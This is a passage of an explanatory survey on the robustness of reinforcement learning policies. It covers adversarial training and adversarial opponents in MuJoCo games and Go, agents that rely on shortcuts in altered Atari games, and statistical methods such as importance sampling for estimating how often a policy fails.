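Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller in simulation, replacing its usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting controller. The new adversaries did not topple the robot in simulation, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, or on the real robot, where an operator was also pushing it. The robot followed commands about as accurately as before, with average speed errors changing by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

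One round of repair may fix only the weakness the adversary found. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of the blind policy's original training. The first adversary learned to push the robot to the left. After the repair, a new adversary pushed it to the right, and only a second repair made it more stable in both directions. Each adversary's training run tends to settle on a single attack, so ruling out every attack in a set would require formal verification.

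### Opponents that hardly play

An attacker can disturb a policy by controlling its opponent in a game, without tampering with sensors or pushing a robot directly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) attacked publicly available policies for two-player games between simulated MuJoCo bodies. These policies had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

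In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in a penalty shootout also stayed on the ground. In sumo, a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal players.

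To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements by always showing the runner a typical starting position for the blocker. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

The adversary's postures were unusual, and they were also selected for their effect on this runner. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the falls, because a blocker that lay limp or moved at random also looked nothing like a normal opponent but won less than 1% of games.

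Adversaries were much less successful in sumo between four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because each ant observes only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for the humanoid. The ant's stability may also help, since the ant did far better than the humanoid in the relay tests, which involved no adversary.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner trained further against only this adversary lost its ability to beat the normal blocker. Training against both raised the normal blocker's win rate only from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, which won at least as often as the original adversary had. The new adversaries won by lying in the way and tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining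 had at least removed the original confusion.

### KataGo

Attacks of this kind also work on KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones and KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe. The attack can succeed even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to possible positions before each move. A Go expert on the research team learned to win this way without a computer's help.

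Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to its training games. This stopped the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of games against a May 2024 network, even when that network used 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 network that used 512 visits per move, by getting it to give away two stones.

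Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. Their last defence replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different architecture, but cyclic attacks beat that too. The repaired networks had been trained on many examples of the attack and still failed against variations that a human amateur could easily handle.

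### Side effects of adversarial training

Training against small pixel changes can make a policy more vulnerable to other changes. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared ordinary double DQN policies with policies trained by two adversarial methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN penalises a policy if a permitted change to the image could change which action has the highest estimated return. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's return estimates under all permitted changes, and penalises overlaps between the bounds for different actions when they could lead to a worse action.

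Korkmaz then altered the Atari images in ways that did not depend on the policy, such as brightening them, rotating them slightly or adding compression artefacts. For several of these changes, the ordinary policies tolerated a wider range than the adversarially trained ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of each pixel made the adversarially trained policies collapse but barely affected the ordinary ones.

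The advantage depended on the type and strength of the change. In a separate comparison on Bank Heist and Pong, Korkmaz applied changes at fixed strengths already known to harm ordinary policies, and performance collapsed for nearly all the policies. SA-DDQN was the clear exception. Blurring the images in Bank Heist lowered its score by 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary policy.

An earlier experiment suggests why brightness is a problem. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that the smallest perturbations that changed an SA-DDQN policy's action had less fine detail and varied more gradually across the image than those for an ordinary policy. Adversarial training had removed some sensitivities and created others. A uniform change in brightness is the extreme case of a gradual perturbation, because it doesn't vary across the image at all.

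The stated guarantees of these adversarial training methods do not cover brighter images. SA-DDQN's training covered changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, or one brightness level in an ordinary image. If Korkmaz's brightness values use the usual scale of 0 to 255, even the smallest was about three times that limit. Poor results on brighter images therefore do not contradict the guarantees, but the limit does not explain why the ordinary policies did better. SA-PPO humanoids had a similar limitation in the relay tests.

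Ayabe and colleagues found the same dependence on the type of disturbance when they continued training their policies with different torque errors:

| Further training | Hopper: no errors | Hopper: random | Hopper: adversarial | Ant: no errors | Ant: random | Ant: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Without errors | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 | 127.7 | 103.4 | 32.9 |
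| With random errors | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 | 134.2 | 104.6 | 56.2 |
| With adversarial errors | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

Training with either random or adversarial errors gave the best results against the same type of error and helped somewhat against the other. The hopper's normal score fell from 111.1 to 84.3 after adversarial training, but it fell almost as far, to 88.5, after extra training without errors, so most of the loss seems to come from the switch to a new training phase. The ant's normal score rose in every case.

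### Reducing the cost of robustness

Newer methods adjust the strength or frequency of attacks during training. Ayabe and colleagues made adversarial errors more frequent when the policy's score improved and less frequent when it dropped. After a million steps, the hopper scored 100.2 normally and 87.9 under attack, both higher than with a fixed frequency. Its normal score then fell to 75.0 at two million steps and recovered to 97.5 at three million, so the balance between normal performance and robustness was not stable.

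*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the size of the perturbations. Errors compound over an episode, so an attack of fixed strength can make some situations hopeless and leave others so easy that the policy learns nothing from them. With moderate settings, the adaptive attacks produced policies that withstood a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their normal performance. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou instead automatically adjust the weight training gives to robustness relative to reward.

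Measuring the loss in return requires strong attacks as well as good defences. In their work on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues trained PPO policies with six defences and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers that falsified observations. SA-Reg (the method behind SA-PPO) and Radial try to limit the harm from a false observation at each step. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy alongside an adversary. WocaR-RL and the team's own method, Advis, estimate the worst-case return over many steps and train the policy to improve it. The table gives the normal return, followed by the return under the most damaging attacker.

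| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

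On the hopper and the walker, Advis had the best worst-case return, but its normal return was more than a quarter below the highest. A low normal return did not guarantee robustness, since Radial had the lowest on the walker and still lost most of it under attack. The comparison has no ordinary PPO policy, so it cannot show how much each defence reduces normal performance relative to standard training. Results on the walker also varied widely.

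Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 different settings and found that those that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another. The strongest 5% against each defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others. Earlier evaluations typically used 30 to about 200 attackers, so some defences may have looked robust only because nobody had tuned an attack for them.

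## Changed physics, changed games and learned shortcuts

An adversary usually disturbs the policy's observations or actions without changing the physics or rules. In a changed task, the transition function, the reward or the mapping from states to observations differs from training for the whole episode. For example, pushing a hopper with 60 newtons every 250 steps is a disturbance, but making its motors 20% weaker throughout the episode changes the task.

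A low score on a changed task is harder to interpret, because the change may have made the task impossible. If a hopper's motors are weak enough, for example, no policy can make it hop, so the low score is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. The tester therefore needs some idea of how well another controller could do on the same task. Benchmarks that change the physics compare training algorithms with one another. The main benchmark that changes games compares policies with people, and most of its changes make the games easier.

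Even a genuine fault can have different causes. The policy may lack a skill that training never demanded, or it may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that coincided with the right action in training but may not elsewhere. For example, the grid-world agent used its position to tell whether it held the key. The score does not distinguish between these causes, but the agent's behaviour can help. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, placed extra onions and dishes around the kitchen of the game Overcooked before play began, and found that trained agents more often lost their competence than competently pursued a wrong goal.

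### Frozen policies under changed physics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates in-training tests, which apply a change from the start so that the agent can learn to cope with it, from post-training tests, which apply the change only after training has ended. The post-training tests match the situation of a downloaded policy.

They trained PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, to the observations or the actions. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially for policies trained without it. Noise is a disturbance rather than a change in physics. Gu and colleagues changed the physics by varying gravity and wind for the ant and the length of the torso and foot for the hopper. They used an algorithm designed for changing physics, and its performance still fell significantly. But they tested it only during training,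 so the result does not show how a frozen policy would perform.

In October 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, published a much larger test of frozen policies. They compared six standard algorithms with 14 designed for robustness. Eight of the 20 learn by interacting with a simulator, including PPO and SAC, and the other 12 learn "offline", from a fixed set of recorded data. The team trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the weights, and ran 20 episodes under each of the changed conditions, 110 for each way of learning. These are some of the changes, as multiples of the normal value unless the table gives a unit:

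| Task | Property | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, walker, HalfCheetah | Gravity, body shape, motor strength | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Robot arm reaching for a point | Body shape | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Ball in a U-shaped maze | Friction | 10 newtons | 40 newtons |
| Car racing | Grip of the road surface | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Lunar Lander (offline only) | Engine power | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
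| Lunar Lander (offline only) | Wind | 5 and 10 newtons | 25 and 30 newtons |

To combine tasks, they rescaled each average return R to

S = 100 (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are fixed reference returns for the task. For the hopper these are the published returns of a random policy and an expert, which makes one point worth about 33 units of return. For the walker a point is worth about 46 units, and for HalfCheetah about 124.

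The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. Part of the lead has nothing to do with robustness, because the robust algorithms build on different standard ones, some of them stronger than others. Comparing each robust algorithm with its own base gives smaller gains:

| Type of robust algorithm | Algorithms compared | Gain over own base | 95% interval |
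|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning objective | 3 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, varies the training environment | 2 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning objective | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, alters the training data | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Some of the online gain may also come from how the algorithms were trained. The two versions of ATLA, an adversarial training method, trained for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them. Another robust algorithm, DR-SAC, uses domain randomisation, which draws new physical parameters for every training episode. For the hopper, walker and HalfCheetah, it drew gravity, body shape and motor strength from between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal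 values. The mildest test level on those bodies is therefore at the edge of DR-SAC's training range, and only the stronger levels test it on unfamiliar physics.

### Which algorithm copes with which change

In a separate set of tests on the hopper, DR-SAC did best among the online algorithms when the physics changed or actions took effect late. ATLA-SA-PPO, which combines ATLA with a penalty on sensitivity to false observations, did best under errors in observations or actions. Both algorithms led on the kind of change they were designed for and on one other. The best offline algorithm also varied with the change, but without this pattern.

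Scores also depended on the base algorithm. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC and its robust versions, generally scored higher on the walking and running tasks, while PPO and related algorithms did better in the maze and the car race. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing old experience helps most when a task gives frequent rewards.

They also combined several changes, using ranges adapted from earlier work on real robots, and tested the strongest online and offline algorithms. Altered physics lowered scores the most, both on the hopper and on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. A delay of one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds, lowered the hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a balancing body often falls when a correction comes late. Moving the arm's target by 25 cm lowered its score by about a quarter. With every change applied at once, both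 algorithms scored less than half their normal results.

A policy can also score well under changed physics while behaving unsafely. Chen and colleagues had a simulated arm open a drawer under altered friction, masses, motor settings and delays. SPiDR-PPO, an algorithm that also learns to respect a safety limit, succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomisation succeeded about as often. But PPO with domain randomisation never stayed within the limit on strain at the arm's joints, whereas SPiDR-PPO did so in 84% of episodes.

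For policies that rely on camera images, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it hurts performance. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language-action model to put a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level of each change, the model kept 95% of its normal score under altered gravity but only 33% with blurry images. Brightening altered the images about seven times as much as blurring did but barely lowered the score.

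### Easier versions of Atari games

Most of these changes could make a task harder for any controller, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests policies on games that should be easier than the originals, or at least no harder. Its software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs, so it doesn't need the proprietary source code. It offers more than 224 variants of 33 games. For example, one Freeway variant stops the cars while a chicken crosses the road, and one Kangaroo variant removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player.

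The team tested 32 variants of 17 games. Most of the policies came from public repositories: DQN, three of its refinements (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The team trained its own PPO policies. All the agents were trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. Each played 30 episodes of every game and variant available to it, ten with each of three random seeds. At each step the emulator repeated the previous action with a probability of 0.25, which made the games less predictable.

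To check that the variants were not harder, the team recruited 128 people who were not professional players and assigned each of them one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes that were scored, then played one variant for 15 minutes. The table gives the scores on the original and the variant for all 15 games in that study. The scores are interquartile means. For people, the team calculated this mean for each person and then averaged the results.

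| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
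| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
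| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
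| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, and their score on Ms. Pac-Man fell by about a third. The paper suggests that players were tired by then or had learned a route that suited only the first maze.

The team measured the change in performance as

((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|,

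where M and M′ are a player's scores on the original and the variant, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15 variants, and the other algorithms generally lost more. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score actually rose. Random play beat it on both versions and gained more from the change, so the formula counts a loss.

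### Pong with a motionless opponent

Pong gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the "lazy enemy" variant, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, but the ball and the agent's own paddle work as before, and everything on the screen looks familiar.

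DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21 where random play scores about −21. C51, MDQN and i-DQN also lost most of their points. An agent that followed the ball would have kept its score, so these agents had evidently been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was going.

The usual tools for explaining a network's decisions had not revealed this. They highlight the parts of the image that affect the chosen action, and for PPO they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. These highlights can show which parts of the image a network uses, but not how it uses them.

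Every agent could use the shortcut, but not all of them depended on it. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, a difference that could be due to chance. Two PPO agents that received simplified images of the objects without the background still scored 12.

### Does a lower score prove a shortcut?

The paper draws the same conclusion about the other games, with an argument that has four steps:

1. An agent that has learned the skills a game requires should do at least as well on a version that requires no further skill.
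2. People keep or improve their scores on the variants, so the variants require no further skill.
3. The agents' scores collapse.
4. The agents had therefore not learned those skills, and succeeded on the original games by shortcuts.

The first step doesn't account for the possibility that an agent knows what to do but fails to recognise the situation. When PPO's boxer was turned red, its score fell from 99 to −1. PPO sees the screen in greyscale, so the new colour changed only the boxer's brightness in its input. A PPO agent whose input shows only the objects' locations scored 96 with either colour. PPO can evidently learn a way of boxing that works with both colours, and the ordinary agent may have failed only because it no longer recognised its own boxer.

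In Breakout, PPO's performance depended on the color of some objects but not others. It scored 413 with all the bricks red, about the same as its usual 391, but only 4 with the ball and paddle red. The ball had looked the same in every training episode, so the agent could not have learned that its brightness was unimportant. Calling this a shortcut would extend the term to any reliance on how the training images looked. In Pong, by contrast, the agent used something else even though the ball was visible and it could have followed it.

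Some variants also remove the agents' main source of points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching the baby kangaroo, and trained agents concentrate on the punching, according to the paper. Without monkeys, PPO scored 0, and so did the agent that sees only object positions, which rules out colour as the explanation. The agents had learned to score points without climbing to the baby as the game's designers intended, but their reward had never required the climb. Enemies in Seaquest are also worth points, so removing them makes the game safer but takes away much of what the agents had learned to do.

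Freeway suggests another explanation. When the cars stood still at certain places on the road, PPO's score fell from 31 crossings to 8 and MDQN's from 34 to almost none. But in another variant with stationary cars, called "stop all cars edge", PPO scored 39 and MDQN 40, more than in normal traffic, so stationary cars alone do not cause the failure. The agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which works in moving traffic but leaves the chicken waiting forever behind a parked car. The experiment did not test this explanation.

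### People as a yardstick

The second step assumes that a change that is easy for people is also easy for a network. People already know that a parked car is harmless and that a red ball is still a ball. The instruction page for the Freeway variant also told the human players that all the cars had stopped, while the agents had only the picture.

Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Everyone played the original game first and the variant second, and no comparison group played the original twice. Beginners are probably still improving after less than half an hour of play. The agents had finished training and often scored close to the maximum, so their scores had far more room to fall.

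In Pong, for example, people improved by about 55% on the variant by the team's measure, while DQN lost about 86%. But people averaged −12 on the variant and DQN averaged −15, with overlapping margins of error, so people were not clearly better at it than DQN. The percentages differ so much because people were much worse than DQN at the original game.

This objection does not explain the largest gaps. In Frostbite, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, human beginners scored far more on the variant than any agent that plays from the full image. In Kangaroo, the best of those agents scored 81, while people averaged 2,431.

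Training a new agent on the variant with the same algorithm would be a fairer test of the variant's difficulty. If the new agent did well, the variant would be learnable from the same images, and the failure would be a fault in the old agent. Showing which cue the old agent had used would still require a targeted change, like the one in Pong.

### Agents that lost less

Some variants raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. In Asterix, changing the player to Obelix raised C51's score from 7,766 to 81,812 and IMPALA's even more. Random play also scored about nine times as much, so the variant simply gives out more points, but DQN's and PPO's scores still fell. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stayed still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

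Agents that receive a list or map of objects instead of the raw screen were more robust overall. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the objects' properties, were the most robust. They lost about 20% of their performance across all the variants, and less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants that people also played. Most colour changes had little effect on the object-based agents, but gameplay changes still caused large losses. In Kangaroo without its dangers, all of them scored 0. Some also scored lower on the original games, so they had less performance to lose. The agent that sees only object positions scored 7,958 on the original River Raid, about half the score of ordinary PPO.

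Among the agents playing from raw images, only IMPALA had an average score on the variants that stayed above that of expert human players. The paper attributes this to how IMPALA collects experience and updates its policy. Its network may also have helped, since the main text describes it as more complex than the other agents' network. But an appendix describes PPO's network as IMPALA-style too. If that is right, the network alone cannot explain why PPO did so much worse.

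## Estimating how often a policy fails

Statistical verification runs a frozen policy for a number of episodes, counts the failures, and uses the count to bound the failure probability p at a stated confidence. If failures are common, a few hundred episodes are enough. But the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, and for very reliable policies it can exceed the number of episodes used in training.

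### What clean episodes show

Suppose a tester draws n starting states independently and the policy succeeds from all of them. If its failure probability were p, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every p for which that chance is below 5%, and the largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The Zoo's PPO walker had no failures in 300 episodes, so its upper bound is about 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

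A 95% confidence level means that testers who use this method will get a bound below the true p in at most 5% of their tests. It does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, since that chance also depends on how common reliable policies are. The method requires independent episodes. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, rerunning an episode from the same starting state repeats the same outcome.

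### Bounds when some episodes fail

With k failures, the upper bound is the largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. It solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this exact bound as their point of comparison. When failures are rare, it comes to about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 17/n for ten.

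The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from applying the same reasoning in both directions, with 2.5% at each end. The Zoo's TQC walker fell in 17 of 300 trials, which gives an interval of 3.3% to 8.9%.

Many programs instead use a normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes. This works badly for rare failures. If no episode fails, s is zero and the interval shrinks to 0, however short the test was. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a software package that runs such tests on any Gymnasium task. The package uses the normal approximation for probabilities unless the user asks for the exact method. For a policy that crosses a grid with moving obstacles, it reported a collision probability of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and the estimate met its precision requirement after 1,000 episodes.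 Even if none of those episodes had a collision, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

The normal approximation can also be too optimistic when there are some failures. A HalfCheetah policy in the same experiments finished with a negative return in 0.9% of 2,000 episodes. The package's interval was 0.49% to 1.31%, while the exact interval was 0.53% to 1.42%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it needed about twice as many episodes in these experiments.

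### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of episodes is wasteful if the policy is clearly good or clearly bad. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, compares two possible failure rates after every episode and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough.

Suppose a tester wants to accept policies that fail 0.1% of the time and reject those that fail 1% of the time, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. The tester keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln 10, or 2.30, because a failure is ten times as likely under the higher rate. Each success subtracts ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, because a success is slightly more likely under the lower rate. The tester rejects the policy if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94.

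A policy with no failures passes after 326 episodes, and each failure adds about 254 to the number of successes needed to pass. The test rejects a policy that fails twice within the first 185 episodes. If the true failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%, the test may either pass or reject the policy.

A tester can't get the same saving by recalculating the ordinary bound after every episode and stopping once it looks good enough. Each recalculation is another chance to be wrong, so the real confidence would be below 95%.

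### Failures too rare for random testing

Estimating a small failure rate takes more episodes than bounding it. If the true rate is p, the relative standard error of the rate observed over n episodes is about 1/√(np), so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p episodes. An absolute error limit doesn't help, because an error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish one failure in 200 episodes from one in 100,000.

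Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that decides one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles, and to be 95% confident that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

They measured how much effort random testing takes in two simulated tasks, with five trained policies for each. In one, a policy trained with D4PG, a successor to DDPG, had to keep a humanoid standing. The starting poses came from episodes in which another trained policy had stayed up, so a fall from one of them was the fault of the policy being tested. In the other task, a policy drove a car around randomly generated tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, and failed if the car hit a wall.

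The median humanoid policy failed once in about 110,000 episodes, after nearly 300,000 episodes of training. The chance of seeing at least one failure in N random episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/110,000)ᴺ,

which reaches 95% at about 330,000 episodes. The test would therefore have to be longer than the training. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would see no failures about 91% of the time.

### Learning from weaker policies

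A program that predicted which starting conditions were likely to make a policy fail could direct testing towards them. It needs to learn from examples of failure, but a reliable policy provides almost none. Uesato and colleagues solved this problem by training the program on data from earlier in the policy's training, when it was weaker and failed more often.

For each training episode, they recorded the starting state, the stage of training, the amount of exploration noise and whether the episode failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which failures were very common, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability of failure from start x, for a given stage of training and amount of noise.

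The predictions tend to be too high for the finished policy, but this does little harm if the same starts remain the hardest. Suppose the true probability of failure from start x is g(x)h, where g(x) depends on the start and h on how weak the policy is overall. Searching for failures requires only a ranking of the starts, and the estimation method described below requires only their relative probabilities. If the network gets g(x) right, an error in h affects neither.

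The search has three steps:

1. Draw many starts from the usual distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, and calculate f(x) for each.
2. Run the policy from the start with the highest prediction.
3. If it succeeds, draw a new set of starts and try again.

Calculating a prediction takes much less computation than simulating an episode. The table gives the median expected number of episodes before the first failure across the five policies, with the range in brackets.

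| Task | Random starts | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. One of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all those conditions but still failed from others, so this method could never have found its failures.

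### Turning a biased sample into a failure rate

A search finds failures without showing how common they are, because it picks difficult starts on purpose. Importance sampling also favours difficult starts, but corrects for how much it favours each one. If a start comes up 20 times as often as it normally would, a failure from it counts as one-twentieth of a failure. With μ(x) as the usual probability density of start x and q(x) as its density in the test, the estimate is

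p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = μ(x)/q(x),

and cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 otherwise. On average the estimate equals p, provided that q can produce every start from which the policy might fail. The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies from one test to the next.

The best choice comes from a short calculation. The variance of one weighted outcome is

∫ μ(x)²f(x)/q(x) dx − p²,

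where f is now the true probability of failure from each start. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is smallest when q(x) is proportional to μ(x)√f(x). The tester should therefore favour each start according to the square root of its failure probability. To do this, Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary start, keep it with probability √f(x), and repeat until they keep one.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 10% of the time, while the other 99% fail 0.01% of the time. The overall failure probability is 0.11%. The square roots of the two groups' failure probabilities are 0.316 and 0.01. Their shares of the best test are proportional to 0.01 × 0.316 = 0.00316 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so it draws hard starts about 24% of the time. A failure from a hard start gets a weight of 0.041, and one from an easy start gets 1.31. This test produces a failure about every 41 episodes, compared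 with every 910 in random testing. Random testing needs about 6.5 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

In this example, favouring starts in proportion to f itself, rather than its square root, would be no better than random testing. It would draw hard starts 91% of the time and too few easy ones, which account for 9% of all failures. A rare failure from an easy start would then have a weight of 11 and could distort the estimate. The square root matters only when chance affects the outcome. In cart-pole with a deterministic policy, f is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root, and the ideal test would draw only the starts that fail.

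Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, which they had measured with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. To be accurate 95% of the time, their method needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. Estimation took far more episodes than the 33 the search needed, because a good estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, not just the easiest one to find.

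The method also helps choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

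### When the policy fails in new ways

The method depends on the finished policy failing from roughly the same starts as its weaker predecessors. If training introduces a new weakness, the predictor may give a very low probability of failure to the starts that expose it, and the test will seldom draw them.

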